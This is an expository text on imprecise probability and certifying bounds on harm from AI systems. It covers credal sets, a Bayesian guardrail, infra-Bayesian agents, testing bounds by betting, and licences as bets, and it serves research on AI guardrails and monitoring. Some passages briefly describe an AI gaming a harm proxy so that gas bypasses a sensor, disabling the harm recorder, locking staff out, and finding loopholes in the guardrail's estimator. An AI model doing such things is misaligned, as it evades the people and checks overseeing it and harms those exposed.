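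Another response is to replace the generalised Bayes rule. *Constriction for sets of probabilities* (2023) gives dilation as one motive for studying rules that can narrow the interval instead. *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating* (2017) warns that choosing a rule also means choosing an assumption about how information came to be missing, and that imprecise models can produce contraction and sure loss as well as dilation. Contraction, in which the interval shrinks whatever someone learns, would be a worse fault than dilation in a safety verifier, because a developer could lower the bound on harm by running a test and ignoring the result.

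### Whether free information can do harm

Frank Ramsey and I. J. Good showed that someone with a single probability distribution never expects to lose by looking at free information before making a decision. With more than one distribution, dilation can make this result fail. Suppose a buyer offers .012 for a harm ticket on the plant, and the offer stands whether or not the seller reads the gauge first. Before the reading, selling has an expected gain of .002 under both models. After a high reading, the expected gain is −.006 if the gauge is correct and .010 if it is backwards, and after a low reading these two values are reversed. An agent who sells only when every model gives a positive expected gain will therefore turn the offer down after either reading, and so should be willing to pay up to .002 not to see the gauge.

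Wasserman and Seidenfeld turn this into the principle that, roughly, an agent who would reject a gamble after every possible observation should not accept it now. This principle mirrors conglomerability, and dilation always violates it. Wasserman and Seidenfeld find it curious that Walley calls failures of conglomerability incoherent but does not object to failures of this principle. Wasserman considers both kinds of failure unacceptable.

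Walley's theory allows the agent to sell after the reading, because the price of .012 then lies between the buying price of .002 and the selling price of .018, which leaves the agent undecided. If they decided beforehand to sell regardless of the reading, they would keep the expected gain of .002 under both models. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports an argument by Bradley and Steele that Good's result can partly hold when probabilities are imprecise. The loss in the example comes from the agent's habit of refusing when undecided. But a gatekeeper also refuses in such cases, because it vetoes any action whose bound is over the limit.

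Wasserman and Seidenfeld report that when two statisticians, Weichselberger and Pöhlmann, encountered dilation in an expert system, they suggested not gathering the information that caused it. This policy would be dangerous for a gatekeeper, because an operator who wanted approval for a run would have a reason to leave gauges unread. It would be better to find out how the engineer fitted the gauge. If it was fitted correctly, a low reading lowers the bound to .002, and the run can go ahead on better evidence than before.

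## What a verifier commits itself to by certifying a bound

The agent in the earlier examples sells harm tickets because they trade on the plant's credal set. A verifier need not trade at all. When a certificate gives .015 as an upper bound on the probability of harm, someone may have done any of three things:

- proved that every distribution in the credal set gives harm a probability of .015 or less,
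- adopted the credal set as their own basis for action,
- offered to sell harm tickets.

A software firm might supply the proof, while a plant operator relies on it when deciding to start a run and an insurer takes on the liability.

### Why a proof does not set a price

The proof concerns only the credal set:

$$p \in \mathcal{M} \implies p(H) \leq .015.$$

Checking the bound takes some arithmetic at the three corners of the set, and the bound would hold even if nobody had built the plant. The prover therefore asserts only that if some distribution in the set describes the real plant, the probability of harm is at most .015.

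Suppose a buyer offers .016 for a harm ticket. The prover knows that selling has an expected gain of at least .001 under every distribution in the set. This is a reason to sell only for someone who accepts any gamble whose expected value is positive throughout the set, and the proof doesn't require anyone to follow that rule. An engineer who suspects a fault that all three models leave out can agree with every line of the proof and still refuse the .016. Someone who does follow the rule must accept .016 and every other price above .015, so by Walley's definition their upper probability of harm is at most .015.

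The two contradictory audits give another reason to separate proving a bound from adopting it. Suppose one firm had done both audits, certifying .010 for harm from one client's model and .985 for a normal finish from another's. If certifying a bound meant offering to sell bets at that price, the firm would be certain to lose money even though both proofs are correct. Only someone who adopts both bounds is actually exposed to that loss.

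The prover is still responsible for the mathematics. If the firm had certified .012 for all three models, anyone could refute the certificate by pointing to model 2.

Someone who has doubts about the models can adopt a larger set. Suppose a regulator thinks that the credal set is wrong with probability at most .01, and assumes nothing about harm in that case. The regulator's upper probability of harm is then

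$$.99 \times .015 + .01 \times 1 = .02485.$$

With a proved bound of one in a million, the same regulator would still ask slightly more than .01 for a harm ticket. Once the proved bound is far below the regulator's doubt about the model, tightening it further hardly changes the price.

Adopting a credal set is also different from offering bets. Walley's theory describes what a person is disposed to do, and a person can have that disposition without a buyer. An operator can adopt the set and run the plant on that basis without ever selling a ticket. A public offer needs money to cover the payouts and an agreed way of deciding when a ticket pays.

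### One proof with two meanings

The language of a proof can leave open whether its conclusion is about probabilities or about bets. In *A Probabilistic Logic Based on the Acceptability of Gambles*, Gillett, Scherl and Shafer (2006) built a logic in which every sentence describes a gamble. To state that harm has a probability of at most .015, one writes down the sale of a harm ticket for .015, a gamble that brings in .015 for certain and loses 1 if harm occurs.

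They give the logic two semantics, or rules for when a sentence is true. Under the measure-theoretic semantics, we evaluate the sentence with a probability distribution, and it is true if the gamble's expected value is at least 0. Under the behavioural semantics, we evaluate it with an agent's lower prevision, and it is true if the agent would accept the gamble. (Gillett and colleagues count breaking even as acceptable, so the sale at exactly .015 qualifies.)

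The earlier bounds of .004 on a leak and .006 on a fire show how the same steps work under both.

1. Receive .004 and pay 1 after a leak.
2. Receive .006 and pay 1 after a fire.
3. Combine the two: receive .010, pay 1 after a leak and pay 1 after a fire.
4. Since each run ends in only one way, rewrite this as: receive .010 and pay 1 after harm.

Step 3 adds two inequalities between expected values under the measure-theoretic semantics, and combines two sales under the behavioural semantics. Gillett and colleagues prove that their rules are sound and complete under both semantics for any finite list of premises. The same conclusions therefore follow either way, and a reader can't tell from a proof that uses these rules whether its author was reasoning about frequencies of fires or about liabilities.

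The semantics differ on whether an agent can refuse both sides of a trade. Under any single distribution, if selling a harm ticket for .012 has a negative expected value, buying one at that price has a positive expected value, so one side is always acceptable. Under a lower prevision, an agent can refuse both, as the agent with a buying price of .008 and a selling price of .015 does. The logic can't express this difference because it has no sentence asserting that a gamble is unacceptable.

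Gillett and colleagues regard lower previsions as more fundamental than probabilities because lower previsions come more directly from the idea of an acceptable gamble. They also want to study versions of the logic with a weaker rule for moving from a called-off bet to a bet made after the condition is known. The present rule holds under both semantics because each treats a conditional sentence as a called-off bet.

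### What an adopter owes

An adopter may take over the whole credal set or only the certified number, and the number alone commits them to much less. Let f be any gamble on the plant, and let m be the larger of its payoffs after a leak and after a fire. Among the distributions that give harm a probability of at most .015, the highest expected value of f comes either from making a normal finish certain or from giving .015 to the harm with the larger payoff. The selling price that follows from the certificate alone is therefore

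$$\overline{E}(f) = \max\{f(N),\; .985\,f(N) + .015\,m\}.$$

The table compares this price with the one from the credal set. The damage gamble pays 10 after a leak and 8 after a fire.

| Proposed trade | Adopter of the .015 bound alone | Adopter of the credal set |
|---|---|---|
| Sell a harm ticket for .016 | Accepts | Accepts |
| Sell a fire ticket for .016 | Accepts | Accepts |
| Buy a no-harm ticket for .984 | Accepts | Accepts |
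| Sell a fire ticket for .012 | Nothing promised | Accepts |
| Sell the damage gamble for .140 | Nothing promised | Accepts |
| Buy a harm ticket for .007 | Nothing promised | Accepts |

A bound on one event can commit the adopter to trades on another. For example, selling a fire ticket for .016 brings in as much as selling a harm ticket for .016 and costs less after a leak. An adopter who accepts the harm-ticket sale should accept any gamble that does at least as well in every outcome, so they should also accept the fire-ticket sale. By the axioms about multiples and sums, they should also sell ten harm tickets for any total above .150, as long as utility remains linear.

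As with the relief valve, an overall bound helps a gatekeeper very little with individual actions. An adopter who also knows that an action has a probability of at least .2 can bound the probability of harm given that action by .015/.2 = .075. For a tighter bound, they need the world model or a separate conditional certificate.

### When the ticket pays

A harm ticket pays when the harm defined in the safety specification occurs, which for the plant is a leak or a fire. If the models underestimate how often fires happen, the seller pays out more often than expected. The seller also pays for harm from causes that none of the models includes, such as a fire started by lightning, because the ticket depends only on whether harm occurred.

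Other people bear the harm from errors in the specification. Suppose a run finishes normally but vents an odourless gas that makes the neighbours ill. If the specification doesn't count this as a leak, the ticket pays nothing, and the seller has kept every promise.

A run could also end in a way that is not on the list, for example if the control software locks the staff out and never stops. The parties therefore need a rule for unlisted outcomes. The cautious rule would count them all as harm, but the three models give such outcomes no probability, so the seller could no longer rely on .015 under that rule.

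Dalrymple and colleagues require a world model to cover all potential future effects that are relevant to the specification, erring on the side of caution where feasible. This helps with missing causes of fire but doesn't help the neighbours, because effects that the specification ignores don't count as relevant. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that "harm" is vague and has disputed cases. They also warn that an easily measured proxy for harm may track it well in normal conditions but stop doing so once an AI system optimises against the proxy, a problem known as Goodhart's law. If the specification defines a leak as a reading on a certain sensor, an AI trying to raise output may find a way to run the plant that lets gas bypass the sensor. The gap between specified and actual harm can then grow because of the certificate's own success condition, and harm tickets would never reveal it.

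Because an adequate specification is hard to write, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that using several may be better. A seller can then narrow the gap by paying if any of them counts the outcome as harm, though this broader ticket will usually cost more. The ticket also needs a closing date, since an illness might appear three years after the run. Dalrymple and colleagues see an advantage in having to write all this down, because regulators can dispute an explicit assumption. In the example, before anyone starts work on the proof, a regulator could insist that the specification include vented gas.

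### Prices and unknown true probabilities

An adopter can interpret the credal set in two ways. On the behavioural reading, it represents the prices at which they would trade. On the sensitivity-analysis reading, which Walley rejects as a general account, one distribution in the set is correct but nobody knows which, so .015 is a bound on an unknown true probability.

For most calculations, the choice of interpretation makes no difference. Miranda shows that a set of candidate distributions supports the same inferences as the set's lowest expected values. This includes natural extension, since a person can price a new gamble by checking it under every candidate. *Credal Networks under Epistemic Irrelevance* (2017) distinguishes a lower prevision from a lower bound on an unknown expectation, but its results hold on either interpretation. So do many results in *Updating beliefs with incomplete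 observations*, which does not assume that a precise distribution exists. The main mathematical exception is conditioning on infinitely many possible observations, where Walley's prices may not correspond to any set of precise ones.

The readings differ on what would make the bound wrong. If the plant's true probability of harm is .020, someone who adopted a bound of .015 on the sensitivity-analysis reading has a false belief. A seller on the behavioural reading has made no claim about a true probability, so their price isn't false, though it may be unwise and may lose them money.

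On the sensitivity-analysis reading, the set of models can also contain information that prices leave out, since adding mixtures of the models to the set doesn't change the prices. In Miranda's game-show example, Jack knows that the urn holds ten balls, so the share of green balls must be a whole number of tenths. Somebody who knew only his prices could not tell that a share of one quarter was impossible.

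The difference matters most to a regulator when many people rely on the same certificate. Suppose 200 identical plants each complete one run. If the regulator believes that the true distribution is in the credal set, they can expect at most 200 × 0.015 = 3 harmful runs and plan the emergency services accordingly. On the behavioural reading, the regulator learns only that the adopter would take on all 200 liabilities for any total above 3 units, which is evidence about fires only if the adopter has good judgement.

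The sensitivity-analysis reading gives the regulator more information for planning, at least for machinery that plausibly has a true failure rate. But it depends on the set containing the true distribution, which the proof cannot establish. A tired operator's behaviour may have no true distribution, but the behavioural reading still applies to it.

### Bounds on harm under an unknown true theory

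In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024, published at the 2025 Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence), Bengio, Cohen and colleagues use data to narrow a set of models while trying to keep the true one in it. They take the sensitivity-analysis reading, in which one model is correct but nobody knows which. They aim to bound the probability of harm that the correct model gives for a particular action in a particular situation.

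Each theory starts with a prior weight, and Bayes' rule updates the weights as data arrive. The list of theories can be infinite, as long as it is countable. It must contain the true theory, with a prior weight above 0.

In the simpler of the two settings Bengio and colleagues study, the observations are independent draws from a fixed distribution. They choose a "cautious" theory, the one with the largest product of current weight and predicted probability of harm. They prove that after some finite number of observations, this theory's probability of harm is always at least as high as the true theory's. By then the true theory has the greatest weight, so a different theory can have a larger product only if it predicts a higher probability of harm. But nobody knows how many observations this takes, so a user with 500 observations can't tell whether the bound holds yet.

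The other setting drops the assumption of independent draws. Except with a stated failure probability of at most δ, the true theory's weight never falls below δ times its prior weight. Bengio and colleagues compare the reciprocal of this weight to the price of a stock that nobody can expect to profit from holding. The chance that such a stock ever rises to 1/δ times its starting price is at most δ, because otherwise an investor could expect to profit by buying it and selling after the rise.

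This lets the verifier discard some theories. It ranks them by weight and keeps a theory only if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of that theory and all those ranked above it. If α is less than δ times the true theory's prior weight, then with probability at least 1 − δ the verifier never discards the true theory. In that case, the largest probability of harm under any remaining theory is a valid bound at every time and in every situation.

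Suppose we give the three plant models equal prior weights and set δ = .10. Then α must be below .033, so we can use .03. After 500 independent runs without harm, the weights are about 26 per cent for model 1, 2 per cent for model 2 and 72 per cent for model 3. The rule discards model 2, and the bound on harm falls from .015 to .010.

Bengio and colleagues tested these bounds in a simulation where an agent repeatedly chooses among ten actions and learns about their rewards. An unusually high reward causes an explosion and ends the episode. The agent considers 1,024 equally weighted theories, one of which is true, and a guardrail rejects any action whose estimated probability of harm is above a threshold. With α near 0, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions and little reward. With α near 1, it rejected very few, and explosions were frequent. At intermediate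 values of α, it performed about as well as a guardrail that averaged the theories by weight.

A failure probability of .05 would require α to be below .05/1,024, or about .00005, so the useful settings in the simulation had little or no guarantee. The bound often held anyway, but its good overall record came from less dangerous actions. When α was large and an action's true probability of harm was .5, the estimate was usually too low, so a seller of harm tickets would have lost money on the actions that mattered most.

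### Why this bound is not yet a selling price

The bound of .010 in the plant example holds with a probability of at least .90, and a seller has to allow for the cases where it fails. Suppose a gatekeeper will approve a later run only if the bound is .010 or less at that time. Before anyone collects the data, the guarantee limits the probability of harm in an approved run at that time to no more than

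$$.90 \times .010 + .10 \times 1 = .109,$$

if the gatekeeper would approve whatever the data showed, and the probability of approval followed by harm has the same limit in any case. Nearly all of this comes from the allowance for failure. Reducing δ to .01 would require α to be below .0033. Model 2 would then survive the 500 runs, and the bound would go back to .015.

The guarantee also describes how the method performs across all the data it might have received. It doesn't give the bound a 90 per cent chance of being right given the 500 runs that took place, and the seller needs a price given those runs. Someone who accepts the equal prior weights can use the weighted average of the three models, about .0087. Someone who puts the three models in a credal set and applies the generalised Bayes rule would still ask .015, because 500 harmless runs don't change what any single model predicts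 for the next run. The bound of .010 becomes a selling price for a person who decides to act on models 1 and 3 alone, but that decision is again an act of adoption and doesn't follow from the theorem.

Even a willing adopter could not use the simulation's exact Bayesian calculations on realistic models, because they would take far too much computation. In *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, Bengio hopes that neural networks can approximate the weights and that the approximation will improve as computing power grows. He lists the effect of approximation errors as an open problem, including the danger that the AI proposing the actions learns to find loopholes in the estimator.

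The other difficulty is settling the tickets. A theory about when harm occurs and a theory about when somebody records it predict the same data while the records are accurate, so no amount of that data changes their relative weights. If an AI then disables the recorder, the new data favour the theory about records. Bengio and colleagues find that with a small enough α, the rule will very probably keep both theories until the first such failure. If the true theory counts tampering as harm, a guardrail could then block the first attempt. A seller who settles tickets from the records offers no such protection, because the seller pays nothing for a fire that nobody records.

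### How infra-Bayesian offsets change the price

Infra-Bayesianism is a decision theory for agents whose models may all be wrong. Like Walley's theory, it evaluates an option by its lowest value over a set, but the members of the set are not just probability distributions. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, describe each member by a distribution μ, a scale λ and an offset b. It gives a payoff f the value

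$$\lambda E_\mu[f] + b.$$

If every scale is 1 and every offset is 0, the lowest of these values is an ordinary lower prevision. The offsets appear when the agent makes an observation. An agent who uses the generalised Bayes rule ignores what would have happened after a different observation, but an infra-Bayesian agent adds the value of that alternative to the offset.

The example of the pressure gauge that might be fitted backwards shows the effect. A buyer offers .012 for a harm ticket whatever the gauge reads, and the agent plans to sell either way. The gauge then reads high. Each reading had a probability of ½, so the values below include a factor of ½.

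| | Selling after the high reading | Offset from the low reading | Total if the agent sells | Total if the agent refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gauge fitted correctly | −.003 | .005 | .002 | .005 |
| Gauge fitted backwards | .005 | −.003 | .002 | −.003 |
| Lowest value | | | .002 | −.003 |

The infra-Bayesian agent sells, as planned, and keeps the gain of .002 that dilation would otherwise have cost them. (The full update also rescales the values, which doesn't affect the choice.)

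Aryal and colleagues implemented such an agent for problems with few outcomes and small sets of hypotheses. In one test, the more rewarding of two options was usually also a trap. The infra-Bayesian agent had a catastrophe rate of 4 per cent, against 65 per cent for a Bayesian agent that wrongly expected traps to be rare. When traps were rare, the infra-Bayesian agent's caution left it with a median shortfall of 39.6 from the best possible reward, compared with 0.4 for a Bayesian agent with accurate expectations.

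With the plan for the low reading fixed, the agent in the table would sell after a high reading at any price above .002. The generalised Bayes rule gives a selling price of .018. The infra-Bayesian price is lower because selling after a high reading offsets a possible loss after a low one, even though the low reading didn't happen. If the gauge is fitted correctly, the probability of harm is still .018. A regulator who took .002 as an upper bound on that probability would understate it by a factor of nine, so a verifier that uses infra-Bayesian models would have to certify the probability of harm separately from the price.

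## Testing certified bounds by betting against them

Coherence can't test a bound on harm, because any single number from 0 to 1 is coherent. *The Principle of Coherence* (Shafer and Zheng, 2004) applies a similarly weak principle to markets, one that excludes only strategies that are certain to make money. But if a verifier issues a bound before every run, a sceptic can test the bounds by buying harm tickets at the certified prices on each run and seeing whether the bets make money. Nobody has to sell real tickets, because the sceptic can keep the account on paper, using the published bounds and a record of which runs ended in harm.

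### The sceptic's capital

Suppose the bound for the next run is u and the sceptic has capital K. They spend a fraction λ of it on harm tickets at a price of u each, which buys λK/u tickets. After harm each ticket pays 1, so the run multiplies the sceptic's capital by

$$1 - \lambda + \frac{\lambda}{u} \ \text{ after harm, and by } \ 1 - \lambda \ \text{ otherwise.}$$

With u = .01 and λ = .02, a sceptic who starts with 1 spends .02 on two tickets. This leaves them with 2.98 if the run ends in harm and .98 if it doesn't. After 500 deployments, their capital depends only on the number of harms.

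| Harms in 500 deployments | Sceptic's final capital |
|---|---|
| 0 | .00004 |
| 5 | .011 |
| 9 | .91 |
| 10 | 2.8 |
| 12 | 26 |
| 15 | 720 |

If the probability of harm is exactly .01, we expect five harms. With five harms, the sceptic loses about 99 per cent of their money. They come out ahead only if there are ten or more.

The choice of λ expresses a suspicion about the true probability. The multipliers 2.98 and .98 equal .0298/.01 and .9702/.99, so the final capital is the probability of the record if harm has a probability of .0298, divided by its probability if harm has a probability of .01. Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues (2022), in *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference*, explain that betting with this likelihood ratio maximises the expected logarithm of capital for someone who holds that suspicion. A sceptic who suspects .02 should stake only about .01 of their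 capital each time, and one who has no particular number in mind can divide their capital among several values of λ. Neither should stake everything, because the first harmless run would then end the test.

### Ville's inequality

Let p be the probability that the next run ends in harm, given everything that has happened so far. If the bound holds, p ≤ u, and the expected multiplier is

$$p\left(1 - \lambda + \frac{\lambda}{u}\right) + (1-p)(1-\lambda) = 1 - \lambda + \lambda\,\frac{p}{u} \leq 1.$$

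Expected capital therefore never grows, which makes the capital a supermartingale, a process whose expected next value is never above its present one. The runs don't have to be independent. The bound and the stake may also change from run to run, provided that the verifier and the sceptic set them before each run from the same record. A buyer with private knowledge could profit even from a bound that was right given the public record.

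In 1939 Jean Ville proved a limit on how often such a gambler gets rich. *Nonparametric Two-Sample Testing by Betting* (2021) states it for any supermartingale that cannot go below zero. For a sceptic who starts with 1,

$$P\left(\text{capital ever reaches } 1/\alpha\right) \leq \alpha.$$

To see why, let the sceptic stop betting as soon as their capital reaches 1/α. Stopping means staking zero, so their expected capital is still at most 1. If they reach 1/α with probability q, their expected capital is at least q/α, because their capital is never negative. Hence q ≤ α. Bengio and colleagues' argument about the stock that nobody can expect to profit from has the same form.

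For a test at the 5 per cent level, the sceptic needs to multiply their capital by 20. Twelve harms in 500 deployments multiply it by about 26, which is evidence at that level that at least one of the bounds was too low, but doesn't show which. Unless the sceptic was lucky, the fault is in the world model, not the proof.

The probability in Ville's inequality covers every moment at which the sceptic might check the account. Ramdas and colleagues cite an anonymous survey of over 2,000 psychologists in which 56 per cent admitted deciding whether to collect more data after checking if their results were significant. That habit invalidates an ordinary significance test, but a regulator can check the sceptic's capital after every fire without invalidating the test. The result also stands if the capital later falls. If 200 harmless runs followed the twelve harms, the capital would shrink from 26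 to about .45, but it would still have passed 20, which happens with a probability of at most .05 under valid bounds.

This freedom has one limit. Ville's inequality concerns a single betting strategy on a single sequence, and *Two ways game-theoretic probability can improve data analysis* (2023) warns against treating it as permission to change the experiment part-way through. If the operator rebuilds the plant after run 300, the sceptic can still carry their capital forward because the calculation for a single run applies to any new bound they bet against.

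Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, use the same capital process to monitor deployed machine-learning models, whose error rates may drift as conditions change. They raise an alarm when the capital reaches 1/α. Their guarantee holds for each monitored setting separately, so a regulator who watched 100 valid certificates at the 5 per cent level could see up to five false alarms on average. They also assume that someone reveals the correct answer after every decision, but confirmed outcomes may be scarce in practice. *CENTRY* (2026) describes a method that combines a few true labels with many synthetic ones and still limits false alarms.

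### When the sceptic loses money

A sceptic who loses money has not shown that the bound holds. Suppose the true probability of harm is .02, twice the certified figure. Over 500 deployments, a sceptic who stakes .02 of their capital each time still loses money about 46 per cent of the time, and twelve or more harms occur only about 30 per cent of the time. A sceptic who stakes a fifth of their capital each time does worse, because their capital shrinks towards zero in the long run even though every ticket is underpriced.

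To support the bound, someone has to bet the other way, against the claim that the probability of harm is at least .01. They buy no-harm tickets at .99. *Gaussian-efficient testing by betting on the mean of bounded data* (2026) sets out bets in both directions, which have unequal limits on their stakes. A harmless run can multiply this bettor's capital by at most 1/.99, or about 1.01, so multiplying it by 20 takes 299 harmless runs in a row. Even that refutes only the claim that the probability was at least .01 on every run. Timans and colleagues use the reversed bet when the risk stays constant. Without an assumption like that, a safe record does not show that every run was safe.

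The imbalance grows as the bound gets smaller. For a bound of one in a million, the supporter needs about 3 million harmless runs. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) compares the choice of an acceptable failure rate for AI to aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Supporting that limit this way would take about 3 billion flight hours. Refuting a tiny bound takes much less evidence. A sceptic who stakes one ten-thousandth of their capital on each run against a bound of one in a million multiplies their capital by about 101 when harm occurs. If 10,000 harmless runs came first, they would still finish with about 37 times their starting capital.

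Betting against a bound only helps if the harm happens and somebody records it. With a single deployment and a bound of .01, harm would be strong evidence against the certifier, but if the true probability were .05, there would still be a 95 per cent chance of seeing no harm. Betting hardly tests a bound on a harm that nobody has ever observed. Whether the chance of harm per run is one in a million or one in ten thousand, the probability of no harm in 500 runs is above 95 per cent, and the sceptic then loses the same amount. Vetoed actions don't test the bound at all, because the sceptic gets a refund.

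### Game-theoretic probability

The proof of Ville's inequality assumes that each run has a probability of harm. On the behavioural reading there may be no such probability, only the prices that an adopter has accepted. Glenn Shafer and Vladimir Vovk's game-theoretic probability covers this case. In their basic game, one player, Reality, chooses the outcomes and another, Sceptic, bets on them. The upper price of a payoff is the infimum of the starting capital with which Sceptic can guarantee ending with at least that payoff, whatever Reality does.

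Suppose a ticket pays 1 if the sceptic's capital ever reaches 20 times its starting value during the 500 runs. Someone who starts with .05, copies the sceptic's bets in proportion to their own capital and stops on reaching 1 will never be in debt, and will have at least 1 whenever the ticket pays. The upper price of the ticket is therefore at most .05. This is Ville's inequality again, derived without assuming that harm has a probability.

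De Cooman and Hermans connect the game to Walley's theory through a third player, Forecaster, who commits herself to accepting certain gambles on Reality's next move. Sceptic's possible moves are the ways of taking her up on those commitments. Their Matching Theorem states that every game of this kind in which Sceptic cannot force a gain corresponds to a set of commitments in Walley's sense with the same upper and lower prices, and vice versa. So anyone who adopts the .01 bounds is also committed to selling, for any price above .05, a ticket that pays 1 if the sceptic multiplies their capital by 20. If the sceptic succeeds, the adopter has lost a bet on which they were willing to give odds of 19 to 1.

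The two traditions differ on what to conclude from that. For Walley, losing at long odds doesn't make a price false. Shafer and Vovk rely on Cournot's principle, which *Possibilistic inferential models* states as the rule that a model must be wrong if an event specified in advance happens even though the model gives it effectively zero probability. Testing a certifier requires this principle as well as the prices, and also a judgement about how small a probability must be to count as effectively zero. A regulator deciding whether to close a plant, for example, might want more than a 20-fold gain.

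De Cooman and Hermans propose their own way to score a forecaster, from a version of the weak law of large numbers. If Forecaster's average gain over N commitments turns out to be −x, and the payoff of each gamble varies by at most B, then her own upper probability for what happened was at most

$$\exp\left(-\frac{N x^2}{4B^2}\right).$$

Suppose an adopter sold one harm ticket per run at .01 and saw twelve harms in 500 runs. The average gain is (5 − 12)/500 = −.014. With B = 1, the formula gives .976, which is no evidence against the .01 bound. The sceptic's growing capital gives 1/26, or about .04, for the same record. The formula is weak here because it allows for any gambles with payoffs in the range set by B and takes no account of how rare harm should be. At the same average loss, the formula would reach .05 only after about 61,000 runs.

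Like the sceptic's capital, the score depends only on the prices for situations that Reality reached, so nobody has to know what the verifier would have certified if the first fire had not happened.

### Upper probabilities that are rarely too low

Harm tickets settle after each run, but we may never find out which of the plant's three models is correct. We can test an upper probability for "model 2 is correct" only indirectly, by asking how often the method that produced it would mislead people. Walley (2002), in *Reconciling frequentist properties with the likelihood principle*, turns this into a requirement called the fundamental frequentist principle. Whichever hypothesis is true, the chance that the data give it an upper probability of α or less must be at most α. He suggests requiring this only for α up to about .1, since only low upper probabilities count as evidence against a hypothesis.

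He then shows that the generalised Bayes rule can meet the requirement if the credal set is large enough. Such a set can be built from any prior distribution over the hypotheses by letting a fixed share of the probability go anywhere. A share of 10/19, slightly more than half, is enough for values of α up to .1.

In the earlier example with equal prior weights on the three plant models, 500 runs without harm left model 2 with a weight of about 2 per cent. Walley's method gives model 2 an upper probability of .084, so a verifier could drop it at the 10 per cent level but not at the 5 per cent level.

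Walley's guarantee is closely related to the sceptic's capital. Averaged over the models with equal weights, the probability of the 500 harmless runs is about 16 times their probability under model 2. A sceptic who bet against model 2 with those weights would have multiplied their capital by this ratio. The upper probability of model 2 can fall to .10 only if the ratio reaches at least 10, which happens with probability at most .10 if model 2 is correct. The guarantee therefore holds whatever rule the operator used to stop collecting data.

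The weights must not depend on the data. Walley takes an example from the statistical literature in which a machine produces a number from 1 to 100. Either it draws at random or someone has rigged it to give one particular number. If 37 comes up, the hypothesis "rigged to give 37" makes that result 100 times more probable than a random draw does, and the same holds for any other number. A statistician who picks the best-fitting alternative after seeing the result will therefore always find strong evidence of rigging. Walley's method, with equal weights on the hypotheses, leaves the upper probability of a random draw unchanged.

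Walley admits that this protection results in low power. Before any data arrive, each individual hypothesis has an upper probability above one half, and lowering that probability takes a lot of evidence.

*Possibilistic inferential models* reviews a sharper method, which ranks hypotheses by how well they fit the data compared with the best-fitting one. The upper probability of a hypothesis is the chance, if that hypothesis is correct, of data that fit it no better than the observed data. A record of 500 runs without harm fits model 2 as poorly as any 500-run record can, and its probability under that model is about .0005, so model 2's upper probability is also about .0005. This is far below Walley's .084, but the calculation assumes that the operator fixed the number of runs in advance.

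These upper probabilities are calibrated, because a correct hypothesis gets a value of α or less with probability at most α. They also avoid sure loss when used as selling prices, because for any given data the best-fitting hypothesis has an upper probability of 1, which guarantees that at least one probability distribution satisfies all the bounds. The review limits this claim to prices set after the data are in, and does not consider bets made before the data and settled later.

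A single probability distribution could not do this. The review restates a "false confidence" theorem for hypotheses about continuous quantities. For any probability threshold and any frequency, both below 100%, a method that turns data into a single smooth distribution will give some false hypothesis a probability at or above the threshold at least that often. But calibration alone is not enough, because a method that gives every hypothesis an upper probability of 1 is perfectly calibrated and completely uninformative.

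One can also test the credal set itself. *A calibration test for evaluating set-based epistemic uncertainty representations* (2025) checks whether some mixture of the models in a set is calibrated, with weights that can vary from case to case. This requirement is stricter than a harm bound. If the plant's true probability of harm were .005, no mixture of the three models would match it, since the lowest of them gives .008, but the bound of .015 would still hold.

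### Licences as bets

The sceptic carries the burden of proof in these tests, since the bound stands until somebody wins against it. Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026), in *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, put the burden on the company instead. Their regulator cannot inspect a provider's model and sees only evidence from its behaviour. A provider pays an entry fee C and chooses a licence, which sets how much it may earn, up to a cap R, depending on the evidence. The regulator wants two things from the list of licences:

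- A non-compliant provider cannot expect to recover its fee from any licence.
- Every compliant provider can expect to make a profit from at least one.

Suppose a compliant system has a probability of harm below .01. The fee is 15, and the licence lets the provider earn 250 if 280 independent runs in a row end without harm, and nothing otherwise. If the system's probability of harm is .01, the provider expects to earn 250 × .99²⁸⁰, or 14.99, and doesn't apply. If it is .002, the provider expects to earn about 143 and applies. In effect, the provider starts with the fee as capital and bets all of it on no-harm tickets at .99. Singh and colleagues build licences for repeated evidence from this kind of capital process, with stakes that the provider chooses.

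Their main theorem states that a list of licences with both properties exists if and only if the non-compliant distributions form a credal set. For one direction, if two distributions each give every licence an expected value of C or less, so does any mixture of them. If a rule counted the mixture as compliant, no licence would therefore be worth buying under that distribution. For the other direction, a flat surface separates any compliant distribution from a closed, convex set of non-compliant ones, as in the proof about avoiding sure loss. The regulator can turn that surface into a licence by scaling its payoffs to fit between 0 and R. In Walley's terms, the fee must be at least the upper prevision of every licence over the non-compliant set.

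Rules that look reasonable can fail this condition. Suppose a regulator requires the probability of a fire and the probability of a leak each to be below .01. A provider has two systems. One has a fire probability of .012 and a leak probability of .002, and the other has these figures swapped, so both break the rule. If the provider tosses a fair coin before each run to decide which system to use, fires and leaks each have a probability of .007, and the provider complies. This makes nobody safer, because the total probability of harm is still .014.

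The regulator can close the loophole by treating every mixture of non-compliant distributions as non-compliant. In this example, that means requiring the total probability of harm to be below .01. An honest provider whose only system has a probability of .007 for each harm must then stay out too, although it met the original rule. Singh and colleagues warn that checklists often have this problem. A provider fails by missing any one item, so the set of non-compliant distributions is a union of several convex sets, which is usually not convex.

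They demonstrate the loophole in a simulation with three possible outcomes and three prohibited distributions, such as (.35, .35, .30). The provider chose among these distributions at random, which made all three outcomes equally likely. A regulator who compared the evidence with each prohibited distribution separately granted a profitable licence, but one who tested against the whole credal set did not.

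Another experiment used image classifiers trained to tell landbirds from waterbirds, on photographs where 95 per cent of the waterbirds appeared against water. An ordinary classifier tends to rely on the background. The regulator's prohibited set consisted of mixtures of such a classifier with random guessing. With a fee of 15 and a cap of 250, a provider whose training method reduced this reliance reached the cap, after the regulator used 300 samples to set up the test. The provider of the ordinary classifier never recovered its fee. The difference came mainly from hard cases, such as waterbirds photographed on land. A third experiment, on a simulated fairness rule, used a betting statistic without writing down the prohibited set. The statistic tends to overstate unfairness, so some compliant providers close to the limit stayed out.

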